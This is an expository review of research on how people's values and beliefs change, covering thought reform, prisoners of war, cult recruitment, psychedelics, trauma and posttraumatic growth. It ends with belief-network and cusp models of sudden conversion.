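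Schein followed Americans who still sounded like Communists when they crossed into Hong Kong. Several later wondered how they could have believed what they had said, and several wavered between the two sides. Several others went on believing that they had been guilty and tried to live by the ethical principles they had learned in prison, even when this made them unpopular at home. This last group is the best evidence that coercion can change an adult's values. Schein thought such change required both an effective prison regime and a predisposition in the prisoner, and he noted that some of these people had come to China unsure of what they valued. But he identified the predisposition after he knew the outcome, as Coe did with his suggestible converts.

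Lifton believed that thought reform also left unconscious traces in people who rejected it. This claim is as hard to test as James's idea of hidden ripening, but some traces were visible. Father Luca, for example, ended up critical of much that his Church had done in China, while rejecting the Communists' exaggerated charges against it.

Thought reform was aimed mainly at the Chinese population, and its success rate there is unknown. The 15 Chinese intellectuals whom Lifton interviewed had all left for Hong Kong, so they were by definition the program's failures. Schein reports that visitors to China saw massive conformity. But when Mao invited criticism in his "Hundred Flowers" speech, he received a great deal of it, and defectors said that people often performed self-criticism without meaning it.

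### Prisoners of war in Korea

Chinese forces used a milder version of the program on United Nations soldiers captured in the Korean War. They took custody of most of these men in the winter of 1950–51, and more than 40 percent of the prisoners died within six months. Conditions improved when the survivors reached permanent camps, where they had to attend daily lectures and discussions. The Chinese separated officers from their men, planted informers, and gave extra food and cigarettes to prisoners who cooperated. The most cooperative, known as "progressives", wore a peace dove on their lapels.

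Estimates of how many American prisoners in the Korean War collaborated range from 10 to 70 percent, depending on what counts as collaboration. Schein considers the figures meaningless because the men themselves often couldn't tell whether they had collaborated. A US Army team led by Julius Segal counted only men recommended for court-martial or dishonorable discharge, who made up 15 percent of 3,323 returning soldiers. More than three-quarters of the collaborators the team studied closely had faced few or no threats and little or no physical abuse. Promises of better treatment had influenced nearly all of them. In a book reviewed in Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, the sociologist Albert Biderman argued that military officials had released greatly exaggerated estimates to prove that the Army needed more discipline.

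Whatever the true figure is, it is a poor measure of conversion, and Schein found virtually no conversion. A man could sign a peace petition to get medicine without changing his mind, and some of the men who signed probably did want peace.

Refusing to go home looks like stronger evidence. After the armistice, 23 Americans and one Briton chose to stay with the Communists. Two of the Americans changed their minds during a 90-day waiting period. That left 21, or roughly six for every thousand of the about 3,600 who went home in the main exchange.

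Even these few had mixed motives. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, said he stayed because of racial discrimination in the United States, but he had also lectured to other prisoners on Communist theory and would probably have faced prosecution if he had gone home. Ten of the 21 had returned to America by the end of 1958. James Veneris, however, became a dedicated Communist. He visited the United States in 1976 but went back to China, where he is buried.

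Chinese prisoners of the United Nations made the opposite choice in far greater numbers. In *The Hijacked War*, Chang counts 7,110 who returned to Communist China and 14,342 who went to Nationalist Taiwan, only two of whom were Taiwanese. The United States had run its own program of "prisoner reindoctrination", but these counts are weak evidence that it worked better than Chinese methods. Many of the Chinese prisoners had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists won the civil war, so going to Taiwan may have required no change of values. Nationalist officials had also been organizing defections since early 1951, and Chang asks whether the prisoners had a free choice at all. Some may have gone unwillingly because they feared their campmates.

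### Weekend workshops in London

By the 1970s many parents in the West feared that new religious movements were brainwashing their children. The Unification Church attracted particular suspicion. Outsiders called its members Moonies, after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. According to BRIN, an online catalog of British religious statistics, the sociologist Eileen Barker investigated the church in 1978 and 1979 by collecting questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people attending workshops and 1,621 people who had applied to attend one.

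The workshops used flattery and constant company. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), guests were not left alone for a moment. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

Of the people who attended a two-day workshop, 10 percent joined for more than a week, and 4 percent were still full-time members two years later. Barker (1986) concludes in *Religious Movements* that mind control is hardly an adequate explanation of membership.

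Her figures refute the idea that the workshops were irresistible, but they don't rule out an effect, because 4 percent is probably far more than the share of ordinary Londoners who would have become full-time members in those two years. But people who apply to spend a weekend with a church are already curious about it. To measure the workshop's effect, a researcher would have to turn away some applicants at random and see how many joined anyway.

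Barker also rejects the idea that recruits were unusually weak or disturbed, since psychological tests comparing them with the general population had produced little evidence for it. If neither overwhelming pressure nor obvious weakness explains why the 4 percent stayed, they may have found something in the church that matched what they already wanted, as many voluntary converts do.

### The dispute over brainwashing

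The question became more urgent in November 1978, when over 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking cyanide. Barker writes that brainwashing seemed to explain how adults could kill themselves at one man's command. But nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and several others were shot as they tried to escape. The deaths show how far a group can push obedience, but not how many of the dead had come to value dying for Jones.

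The public was ready to think badly of cults. In a survey of Washington residents two months later, about one in ten respondents said they had heard of a cult the pollster had invented, and more than a quarter disapproved of it. Some families hired "deprogrammers", who abducted members and held them until they renounced their faith.

Defenders of the idea of brainwashing were mostly psychologists and psychiatrists, and several drew on the research from China and Korea. The psychologist Margaret Singer had worked with Schein to study returned prisoners of war. She writes in *The process of brainwashing* that the Korean program revealed how far captors would go to win converts, which is true but does not show that they succeeded. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* connects the same research to new religions and cites emotional disorders and apparent personality changes in some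 recruits.

In a preface he added in 1989, Lifton lists patterns like those of thought reform among the defining features of a cult, along with a worshipped leader and the exploitation of followers. He had heard that deprogrammers were using one of his chapters, and that cult leaders were studying it to show their groups were different. But he never accepted the popular image of thought reform as an all-powerful method of controlling minds, and had dismissed it as early as 1961.

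Defenders can reasonably reply to Barker's numbers that a recruitment method could overpower a susceptible few, just as a drug that poisons one patient in 25 is dangerous. They can also say that she studied the wrong place. The church's camp at Boonville, California, recruited more systematically than other branches, and some English members reportedly thought the Americans were fanatics. Many of the parents who first organized against the church had children who had passed through Boonville, so their impression of the church may have been accurate for that camp.

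Sociologists mostly sided with Barker. She objects that defenders of the brainwashing theory rarely studied current members and relied on former ones, especially people who had been deprogrammed. Former members who left on their own condemned the movements much less. Deprogramming might have taught people to describe their conversion as brainwashing, much as a church can teach its members to describe a sudden moment of salvation.

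The two sides are partly answering different questions. Barker's evidence shows that most ordinary people can leave a workshop. Lifton and Schein studied prisoners, who couldn't leave, and even among them few changed for long. Neither body of evidence settles how much a group can change someone who moves into its commune, gives up outside friends and stays for ten years. People who stay that long are also the ones who wanted to, so the group may not have caused all of the change in them.

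### Psychedelic drugs and beliefs about reality

Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, can produce an overwhelming experience within hours. Researchers can measure a person's beliefs beforehand, fix the dose and choose a comparison group. They could do none of this when studying indoctrination in Chinese prisons.

Several studies concern metaphysical beliefs, or beliefs about what reality is ultimately made of. Timmermann and colleagues, in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, distinguish physicalism (everything is at bottom physical) from idealism (everything is at bottom mental) and dualism (reality has both physical and mental properties). They followed people over time in two studies, one online and one within a placebo-controlled clinical trial. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics and well-being*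 summarizes their result as a shift away from physicalism and toward fatalism and panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature.

*Navigating groundlessness* cites a survey by Davis and colleagues in which half of the atheists who had taken DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, said they had since stopped being atheists. This is the most dramatic figure, but it comes from a weaker design. The respondents were recalling a past change, as most converts are when researchers question them. People whose view of the world had collapsed were also probably more willing to answer the survey than people who had only seen colors.

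Studies with better designs have reached different results. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* reports that Nayak and colleagues first found an increase in non-physicalist beliefs after a single psychedelic experience, but found little or no change in a later study that followed people over time. Faulty memory may explain some of the earlier result, but it can't explain the whole conflict, because Timmermann and colleagues also followed people over time and did find a change. Perhaps the setting matters, since people who take a psychedelic at a retreat may hear more about spirits than hospital patients do.

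Beliefs about oneself may change too. *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* tested a theory that these drugs make the brain hold its existing beliefs less firmly, so that new experience can revise them. Healthy volunteers who had never used a psychedelic took 25 milligrams of psilocybin, and afterward they had less confidence in negative beliefs about themselves. Those whose confidence in these beliefs fell most tended to report the largest gains in well-being four weeks later. The researchers call this preliminary support for the theory, and the correlation doesn't establish which change caused the other. Four weeks is also short compared with Lifton's three or four years.

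Placebos control for expectations less well in psychedelic trials than in most drug trials, because participants can usually tell what they took. A patient who sees the wallpaper breathing an hour after swallowing a capsule knows that she got psilocybin, while one who sees nothing unusual knows that he didn't. If she had heard that psilocybin makes people feel at one with the universe, and later agrees more strongly that mind is more than matter, the change may come from the drug or from her expectations. Giving the comparison group a low dose doesn't help much if they can tell it was low. Researchers can ask participants to guess their group and analyze those who guessed wrong, but after a strong dose there may be too few of them.

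Even a real shift in metaphysical belief need not be a change of values. A chemist who decides that consciousness is fundamental may go on caring about her family, career and garden as before. A single psychedelic experience can also change which living and nonliving things people think are conscious, and this finding could matter more for values. If the chemist has always wanted to protect anything that can suffer and now believes that trees can, she may oppose a road she used to support, which would be another case of representation drift.

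### How many changed, and in which direction

Years later, only 1 of Lifton's 25 prisoners and 4 of every 100 workshop guests still held the new outlook. The rates match by coincidence, since Lifton saw few prisoners and the two studies defined success differently. Still, months of abuse don't seem to have produced a clearly larger share of lasting converts than a weekend of compliments at a workshop. Psychedelics may change a larger share of people, but the DMT survey, in which half of the atheists stopped identifying as atheists, isn't comparable because nobody counted the atheists before they took the drug.

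People often changed in ways that were not intended. Most of the prisoners Lifton studied disliked Communism more after a program meant to make them Communists. Most people who joined the Unification Church soon left it. Therapists usually give patients psilocybin to relieve distress, so a new belief about the nature of reality is a side effect. The people interviewed for *Navigating groundlessness* had found such changes distressing.

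## Value change after trauma

A war or an assault can change people without anyone intending it, unlike the deliberate efforts of prison guards, recruiters and therapists. Many survivors say their priorities changed. Wars and attacks start on known dates, so a values survey already under way can serve as a prospective study.

Psychiatrists use "trauma" to mean an experience of actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, including seeing it happen to someone else. The term doesn't imply that the person's values changed.

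The clinical psychologists Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun coined the term "posttraumatic growth" for improvements they had seen in their patients, according to *Posttraumatic Growth as Positive Personality Change*. *Perceived posttraumatic growth after interpersonal trauma and subsequent well-being* lists five areas of growth: new opportunities, closer relationships, a sense of personal strength, greater appreciation of life and deeper spirituality. Only some of these involve values. A woman who survives a ferry fire and then turns down a promotion to be with her children may have come to rank benevolence above achievement, whereas discovering that she is tougher than she thought only teaches her something about herself.

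Moral injury is lasting guilt, shame or anger in someone who did, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violates their moral beliefs. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated Vietnam veterans, emphasized betrayal by people in authority. The idea mostly depends on values staying the same. A soldier who fires on a car at a checkpoint and finds a family inside suffers because he still cares about innocent lives. The event changes his opinion of himself or his commanders. If he later stopped caring, perhaps to escape the guilt, his values would have changed, but the definition of moral injury doesn't require this.

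### Values before and after a shared threat

*Changes in Personal Values in Pandemic Times* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) is one of the best-designed studies. It surveyed Australians in each of the three years before the pandemic, then 2,321 people in April 2020 and 1,442 late that year. *Value changes during war* (2025) surveyed 600 Jewish Israelis aged 18 to 35 several weeks before Hamas attacked in October 2023 and again eight months later.

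Two older studies have weaker designs. *Values Following a Major Terrorist Incident* (Verkasalo, Goodwin and Bezmenova, 2006) compared Finnish pupils and students surveyed before September 11, 2001, with matched groups of different people surveyed afterward. *Early Adolescents' Value Development at War Time* (Daniel, Fortuna and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 39 Israelis with an average age of 13 four times, starting 12 days into the 2006 war with Hezbollah.

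| Event | Study | Became more important | Became less important | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, Australia | Daniel and colleagues | Conservation | Openness to change; self-transcendence by late 2020 | Openness recovered by late 2020, conservation stayed high |
| War from 2023, Israel | *Value changes during war* | Power over others; security of society | Achievement; freedom of action | No later survey |
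| War of 2006, Israel | Daniel and colleagues | Tradition, power and security, combined | Conformity; benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, combined | No return six weeks after the ceasefire |
| September 11, Finland | Verkasalo and colleagues | Security | Stimulation | Security fell back toward its old level |

Across the studies, people under threat value security and order more and usually value excitement or independence less, as Schwartz's circular model of values would predict. *Changes in values and well-being amidst the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* describes a similar shift in young people after the 2008 financial crisis.

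Concern for others changes less consistently. Benevolence became more important after the financial crisis but less important to the Israeli adolescents. *Character strengths before and after September 11* (2003) found more kindness and love among Americans who took an online questionnaire after the attacks than among those who took it before, though different kinds of people may have visited the website in the two periods. *Changing prosocial values following an existential threat* proposes that danger makes people care more about those close to them, while its effect on concern for humanity depends on their politics. This could explain some of the disagreement between the findings.

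If the threat itself causes these shifts, frightened people should change more. In Australia, people who worried about the virus did change more. In Israel, the pattern depended on whom people feared for. Among those who felt personally threatened, the importance of power rose more and concern for people in general fell more. Among those who feared for someone close to them, the importance of freedom of action fell less and the importance of their own safety fell more. They may well have been thinking less about themselves.

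The largest shift in the table comes from the smallest study, which followed 39 Israeli adolescents. The combined importance they gave to tradition, power and security rose by 1.49 standard deviations in boys and 1.35 in girls, based on the spread of scores in the first survey. Scores varied more by the last survey, and averaging the two spreads reduces the figures to about 1.0 and 0.9. The study had no prewar survey and no comparison group. Eight adolescents missed the last survey, so the researchers estimated their answers statistically. The adolescents also spent most of the war at a summer camp in Detroit, which may have affected their values too. About 70 percent of the boys' increase came more than a week after the ceasefire.

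### Whether the old values come back

A shift that disappears within weeks hardly counts as a change of values. A man who ranks security first during a rocket attack may always have wanted to be safe and now has a reason to think about it. The Finnish results fit this explanation, as do some results from Poland. *Changes in value priorities due to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that several values, including security, became more important two weeks into Poland's first lockdown but returned to their earlier levels two weeks later. Conformity to rules, however, was still higher at four weeks.

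The Australians' conservation values stayed high for at least seven months. But their circumstances had not returned to normal, and the researchers suggest in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that social distancing itself may have kept these values high. Finding out whether the change outlasted its cause would require surveying the same people again after all restrictions had ended.

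The threat in Ukraine has been far more severe, but *Nothing Ever Happened?* found that most values were, on average, about as important to people in 2024 as before the full-scale Russian invasion, although people prayed somewhat more. The paper compared surveys from the two periods. Individuals did seem to change, since their prewar answers poorly predicted their wartime answers, but about as many people moved up as down on most questions.

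This could mean that the war made some people more conservative and others less so. It could also be noise, which raises as many people's scores as it lowers. Noise was considerable in the Dutch values panel too. To separate the effect of the war from noise, researchers would need to know how well people's answers predict their later answers to the same questions over two quiet years in Ukraine.

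Attitudes toward the nation changed more clearly than values did. *What Are the Consequences of the Russian Invasion on Ukrainian Society?* (Verdoes, 2026) compares a survey that ended two weeks before the invasion with one from spring 2024. Emotional attachment to Ukraine rose by 0.8 points on an 11-point scale, and the share of people who felt close to a political party fell from 34 to 11 percent. Attachment did not rise in Norway or in Hungary and Slovakia, so the war probably caused the rise in Ukraine. Ukrainians who stopped feeling close to a party may have kept the same values and considered party disputes less urgent during the war.

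These averages are also weak evidence about trauma. The survey has no question about exposure to violence, and the 2024 round left out occupied and unsafe areas and could not reach people who had fled abroad. Verdoes warns that people who lost someone or had to leave home may have changed in ways the average does not show. Few of the Finns or Australians had been in life-threatening danger. The before-and-after studies therefore mostly describe frightened populations, and trauma survivors may differ.

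### Reported growth and measured growth

Much of the research on survivors relies on the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, a questionnaire that asks people how much they have changed as a result of a crisis. To answer accurately, a survivor has to remember what she was like before, compare that with what she is like now, and work out how much of the difference the crisis caused.

In *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* (2009), Frazier and colleagues tested whether people can accurately report how much they have grown after trauma. They gave undergraduates questionnaires on the areas in which growth is supposed to occur, then repeated them two months later. Between the two rounds, 122 of the students went through what they considered a traumatic event. These students also filled in the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, so the researchers could compare the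 growth they reported with the change in their questionnaire scores.

The growth students reported was generally unrelated to the measured change in their scores. Students who reported more growth had tended to become more distressed since the first survey, while those whose scores improved had tended to become less distressed. Reported growth was more common among students who cope by looking for something good in a bad event, but measured growth was not. Frazier and colleagues concluded that reported and measured growth reflect different processes.

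Measurement noise makes it harder to find a correlation, because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score. Suppose 80 percent of the variation in each score is real and the scores from the two surveys correlate at 0.7. Then only a third of the variation in the differences is real, since (0.8 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7) = 0.33. Even if people knew exactly how they had changed, the correlation between reported and measured growth could reach only √0.33, or 0.58. Noise could therefore hide a modest link, but it is a weaker explanation for why reported and measured growth were related to distress in opposite directions.

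People misjudge how they have changed even without a trauma. Robins and colleagues found in 2005 that students' estimates of how their personalities had changed during four years of college correlated at only about 0.22 with the measured change. *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* points out that people generally believe they are improving as they get older. A car crash survivor who believes this can easily attribute the perceived improvement to the crash.

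Later research has not resolved the doubts about the inventory. Park and Sinnott (2018), in *Testing the Validity of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors*, wrote that nobody had yet shown self-reports of growth to be valid. They surveyed 83 young survivors twice, a year apart, and found that scores on the inventory stayed stable. Questionnaires that also allowed for negative change seemed to capture more of the change people perceived. The inventory asks only about improvement, so a survivor who has become closer to her sister and lost her faith can report only the closeness.

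Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2019), in *Does growth require suffering?*, pooled 122 longitudinal studies with more than 98,000 participants, excluding any that relied on people's own judgments of how they had changed. Self-esteem, relationships and a sense of mastery tended to improve after negative events, but also after positive ones. None of these is a value in Schwartz's sense, so the improvements don't show that people's values changed.

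*What makes a thriver?* notes that people report growth after happy events too. This is a problem for the theory that such reports are only a way of coping with suffering, but it is consistent with the simpler theory that people like to think they have improved.

### What the questionnaires may miss

Defenders of survivors' reports can reply that before-and-after questionnaires don't measure the right kind of change. The woman on the ferry may have given her family the highest possible rating before the fire, which leaves no room for it to rise. She may also mean something different by "family comes first" after thinking she would never see her children again, and this representation drift might not change her score. Growth is also supposed to come from a long struggle, so two months may be too soon to look for it, and distress during that struggle is not evidence against it.

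These objections to Frazier's study are reasonable, but they don't show that survivors' reports are accurate. Researchers could check those reports better by asking people to rank their goals against one another, since a ranking has no ceiling. If the woman kept a work calendar, it would show whether she leaves the office earlier than she did before the fire, and her children would probably have noticed if she does. Most survivors have never taken a values survey, so sources like these may be the only evidence of what they were like beforehand.

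### Personality after major life events

Studies of personality traits are much larger, though they mostly cover ordinary events such as a new job or a divorce. *Life events and personality change* (Bühler et al., 2024) combined 44 studies with 121,187 participants and found small effects. For example, openness fell by 0.18 standard deviations after marriage, and conscientiousness rose by 0.15 after the start of a new relationship and by 0.10 after divorce.

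Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, analyzed seven national panels with 196,256 people. They compared each person's traits at different times, so permanent differences between, say, people who divorce and people who don't could not explain the results. They also adjusted for the way traits normally change with age. The statistically significant changes in traits averaged just 0.05 standard deviations. Overall, the results did not match the predictions they had drawn from the earlier meta-analysis. Openness still fell after marriage, but by only 0.05, and conscientiousness did not rise after a new relationship or a divorce.

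Of the ten events in the study, the death of a spouse is the closest to a trauma. The table shows the significant differences from each person's own usual level, in standard deviations.

| | Two years before | One year before | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | −0.07 | −0.11 | – | – |
| Extraversion | – | – | −0.08 | – |
| Life satisfaction | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.47 | −0.26 |

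Widowhood makes people much less satisfied with their lives for a while but, on average, barely alters their personalities. A few people could still change a lot. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes* reports that researchers have not yet found a reliable set of characteristics that explains who changes after a life event. A widower could also stay as outgoing and anxious as before and still reorder his priorities, because values can change when traits don't, as they seem to in religious converts.

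### Separating the trauma from its consequences

People who were widowed were already less emotionally stable in the two years before their spouse died. Haehner and colleagues think failing health and changes in daily life may explain this. Many of these people were probably caring for a dying husband or wife. A study that began after the death would have missed the decline and used the lower level as the baseline.

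Physical injury also makes it hard to tell what changed a person's values. A builder, for example, might fall from a scaffold in an accident that kills his workmate. A year later he has left the trade and says that money no longer matters to him. Coming close to death might have changed his values, but so might grief, poor sleep from back pain, strong painkillers, or spending his days at home with his children because he can't do his old job. If he hit his head, brain damage could be responsible too.

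A researcher could compare him with builders who watched the accident from the ground and with others who hurt their backs just as badly lifting something at home. If the witnesses changed as much as he did and the men with bad backs did not, his injury probably wasn't the cause. Grief would be harder to rule out, because the witnesses also lost a workmate.

Value change after serious illness is even harder to interpret, because the threat to life and the physical damage come from the same disease. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* includes the diagnosis of a serious illness among the events that researchers have linked to value change. A cancer patient who stops caring about promotion may have learned from the diagnosis that life is short, or may be too tired from chemotherapy to want a promotion. Asking the patient again after the fatigue has lifted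 would help to distinguish these explanations. But some diseases cause fatigue months before they are diagnosed, so even a survey from the week before the diagnosis may not show what the patient valued when healthy.

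## Network models of sudden change in belief systems

The builder's fall from a scaffold was an obvious reason for rapid change, but the churchgoer left after one dull sermon, with no obvious reason to change so quickly. Psychologists, philosophers and physicists have built models in which such sudden departures are expected. In these models, a person's beliefs support one another, so they resist pressure for a long time and then change all at once.

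### Beliefs that hold one another in place

In a belief network, each node is a belief that a person accepts or rejects. Ties are positive between beliefs that support each other, such as "the pastor is honest" and "the church spends its money well", and negative between beliefs that oppose each other, such as "the pastor is honest" and "the pastor steals from the collection". A person has some dissonance if they accept two opposed beliefs, or accept one of two supporting beliefs and reject the other.

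The arithmetic in belief-network models comes from physics. In 1924 Ernst Ising studied a model of a magnet in which each atom points up or down and neighboring atoms tend to line up (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, *Structural balance in complex networks*, 2026). The magnet's energy is low when neighboring atoms point the same way and high when they don't, and the magnet tends to settle into a low-energy state. In a belief network, dissonance takes the place of energy.

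Suppose the churchgoer has four beliefs: prayer works, the pastor is honest, the church does good, and the other members are his friends. Every pair of beliefs has a positive tie of strength 1. A pair is consistent if he accepts both beliefs or rejects both. Each consistent pair lowers the energy by 1, and each inconsistent pair raises it by 1. The energy is −6 whether he accepts all four beliefs or rejects all four, because all six pairs are consistent in both cases.

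Disappointments with the church put pressure on all four beliefs at once. A pressure of 2, for instance, raises the energy by 2 for each belief he still accepts and lowers it by 2 for each one he has rejected.

| Beliefs he has rejected | No pressure | Pressure 2 | Pressure 2.9 | Pressure 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 2 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| One | 0 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
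| Three | 0 | −4 | −5.8 | −6.2 |
| All four | −6 | −14 | −17.6 | −18.4 |

In this model, he reconsiders one belief at a time and changes it only if that lowers the energy. At a pressure of 2, rejecting all four beliefs would lower the energy a great deal, but rejecting the first would raise it from 2 to 4, so he keeps them all. At 2.9 the first rejection would still raise the energy, so he stays as he is. When the dull sermon raises the pressure to 3.1, the first rejection lowers the energy slightly, from 6.4 to 6.2, and each later one lowers it further, so he rejects all four beliefs in a row.

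Complete belief and complete disbelief are attractors, states to which he returns after a small disturbance. If a rumor makes him doubt the pastor for a week, his other three beliefs restore his trust. Once he has left, the same mutual support among his beliefs keeps him away. His disbelief remains stable when the disappointments stop, and it would take encouragement of more than 3 in the other direction to bring him back. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. According to *Toward Understanding of the Social Hysteresis*, researchers have used hysteresis to explain political polarization, persistent problems with vaccination and employees' delayed response to wage incentives.

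The philosopher Paul Thagard developed a general theory of coherence as constraint satisfaction. In this theory, a person accepts some beliefs and rejects others, and weighted constraints connect pairs of beliefs. A positive constraint is satisfied if both beliefs are accepted or both are rejected, and a negative constraint is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. The most coherent combination of accepted and rejected beliefs satisfies the constraints with the greatest total weight.

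Twenty beliefs can be sorted into accepted and rejected in more than a million ways, so Thagard's computer models don't check them all. They give each belief a level of activation, which supporting beliefs raise and opposing beliefs lower, and repeat the adjustments until the levels settle. Thagard applied the method to scientific revolutions, including chemists' switch from phlogiston to oxygen. Coherence alone doesn't favor the churchgoer's complete belief over complete disbelief, because both satisfy the same constraints. Thagard therefore gives observations some acceptability of their own. He has also worked on politics, co-writing *A Complex Systems Approach to the Study of Ideology* (2016) with Homer-Dixon, Leader Maynard and colleagues.

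### Triads and jammed states

Some models treat beliefs as links between concepts instead of as nodes. Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn (2015), in *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity*, give the example of Alice, a soccer fan whose favorite team, the Eagles, faces charges of match fixing. She links the Eagles positively with both soccer and match fixing, but links soccer negatively with match fixing. Multiplying the three signs gives −1, which marks the triad as incoherent. Alice can make it coherent by changing any one link. She might decide the charges are false, stop thinking of the Eagles as a real soccer team, or conclude that match fixing is part of the game.

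The energy of the network is minus the average of these products, so it ranges from −1 (every triad coherent) to +1 (none coherent). In the simulations of Rodriguez and colleagues, everyone has the same five concepts, which makes ten links and ten triads. Each link belongs to three triads, so if a perfectly coherent person reverses one link, three triads become incoherent and the energy rises from −1 to −0.4. To move one concept fully from the things she likes to the things she dislikes, she would have to reverse four links, and she would be less coherent than at the start until she reversed the last one.

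The simulated society has 10,000 people with about five contacts each. At each step, one person passes a randomly chosen belief to a contact. The contact accepts the belief if doing so lowers a combined measure of incoherence and disagreement with neighbors. Otherwise the contact may still accept it, but the more it would raise this measure, the lower the chance. Individuals, and sometimes the whole population, can get stuck in a "jammed" state that is only partly coherent, because any one change would make things worse.

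Even when everyone in Rodriguez and colleagues' model shared the same beliefs, the consensus could break down if those beliefs were incoherent. After the researchers gave random beliefs to 1 percent of the population, people settled on a different, more coherent set. Zealots who never changed their minds could also convert a society, and in one comparison about half as many were needed when their beliefs were coherent. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that wars and economic depressions may allow new ideologies to spread by making old beliefs less coherent. That is plausible, but their results come from rules they chose, not from data on people.

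A later version of the model gives beliefs different strengths. In *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2024) surrounded one simulated person with 39 others. If his beliefs were incoherent, even a few neighbors with coherent beliefs could convert him, and each additional neighbor mattered less. If he started with coherent beliefs, a few neighbors with a rival set had little effect, but beyond a certain number his chance of switching rose steeply.

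If people work this way, a confused person may join a movement after brief contact, while a settled one joins only after long exposure. Testing this would require measuring confusion before anyone joins. The prospective study in Hong Kong and Macau measured distress, which is related to confusion, and found that future converts were at most slightly more distressed than other people. But someone can be distressed and still have a consistent outlook.

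It is also uncertain whether real networks settle as a whole. Vaccario and colleagues reviewed research on coherent triads in many fields, much of it about friendships and alliances between people or countries. They found the strongest evidence for balance in individual triads and the weakest for balance across an entire system. A person could therefore resolve small contradictions all the time without their whole world view ever collapsing.

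### How a network produces a jump

The hierarchical Ising opinion model treats each person as a network of beliefs and connects people in a larger network. In van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp's *The polarization within and across individuals* (2020), a person's network is reduced to a single number, *x*, which represents their opinion and is negative on one side of an issue and positive on the other. It depends on information, *I*, which covers everything that pushes the person toward one side, and on attention, *A*, which makes their beliefs line up with one another.

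The reduction relies on an approximation that physicists also use for magnets. Instead of tracking every tie, it assumes that each belief responds to the average of the others. Call this average *m*, the total strength of a belief's ties *W*, the push from outside *p* and the raw level of attention *a*. The average then settles where

*m* = tanh(*a*(*p* + *Wm*)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. For small *m*, this is approximately

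*m*³ − 3(*aW* − 1)*m* − 3*ap* = 0.

Writing *x* for *m*, *A* for 3(*aW* − 1) and *I* for 3*ap* gives the equation of the model:

*x*³ − *Ax* − *I* = 0.

So *A* = 0 does not mean that a person pays no attention. It means that attention is at the critical level, *a* = 1/*W*, above which hysteresis appears. (*Consensus Formation Among Mobile Agents in Networks of Heterogeneous Interaction Venues* (2023) writes this critical level into the equation explicitly.)

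In the Santa Fe Institute's *Psychological Network Models*, the psychologist Han van der Maas simulates ten beliefs, each with a tie of 0.1 to every other. *W* is therefore 0.9, and the critical level of attention is about 1.1. The beliefs mostly end up mixed when attention is 0.1, but nearly all line up on one side or the other when it is 2. This matches the mere thought effect, in which simply thinking about something makes a person's attitude toward it more extreme.

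The jump is easier to understand if *x* is the position of a ball rolling through a landscape of height *x*⁴/4 − *Ax*²/2 − *Ix*. The equation holds where the ground is level, and the ball can rest there. It stays there only if the ground curves upward on both sides, which requires 3*x*² to be greater than *A*. A valley disappears when 3*x*² = *A*, or *x* = ±√(*A*/3). Putting this into the equation gives 27*I*² = 4*A*³. When 4*A*³ is greater than 27*I*², there are two valleys, and the ball's position depends on where it was before. Mathematicians call this shape the cusp.

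For *A* = 3, one valley disappears at *I* = 2 and the other at *I* = −2. In the table, *x* is the churchgoer's opinion about leaving and *I* is the strength of the case for leaving, both in arbitrary units. The last column shows someone whose attention is only at the critical level.

| *I* | *x* as *I* rises, *A* = 3 | *x* as *I* falls, *A* = 3 | *x* in either direction, *A* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
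| −2 | −2.00 | Jumps from 1.00 to −2.00 | −1.26 |
| −1 | −1.88 | 1.53 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 1.88 | 1.00 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.99 | 1.24 |
| 2 | Jumps from −1.00 to 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.26 |

As *I* rises from −2 to 1.9, the churchgoer's opinion rises only from −2 to about −1.2, so he still seems committed after almost all of the pressure has built up. At *I* = 2, his opinion jumps from −1 to 2. If the case for leaving then weakens until the arguments are even (*I* = 0), his opinion falls only to 1.73. He returns only when *I* reaches −2. The curve gives a mathematical form to James's idea of motives that develop outside a person's awareness, although the equation doesn't specify that the churchgoer is unaware of the pressure.

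At *A* = 0, the opinion does not jump. The equation becomes *x*³ = *I*, so each level of information corresponds to exactly one opinion, and the opinion follows the same path whether information rises or falls. The opinion can still change quickly. As *I* rises from −0.1 to 0.1, *x* rises from −0.46 to 0.46, which would look like a jump in a yearly survey.

Van der Maas's book on these models, *Complex systems research in Psychology* (Santa Fe Institute), explains how to tell a jump from a fast but smooth change. If the pressure stops increasing halfway through a smooth change, the person's opinion stops changing too. At *A* = 0, for example, someone with *I* fixed at 0.03 will stay at an opinion of 0.31. In a jump, the halfway point is unstable, so the opinion keeps moving to the other side even without further pressure. A record of the person's opinions over time may look the same in both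 cases.

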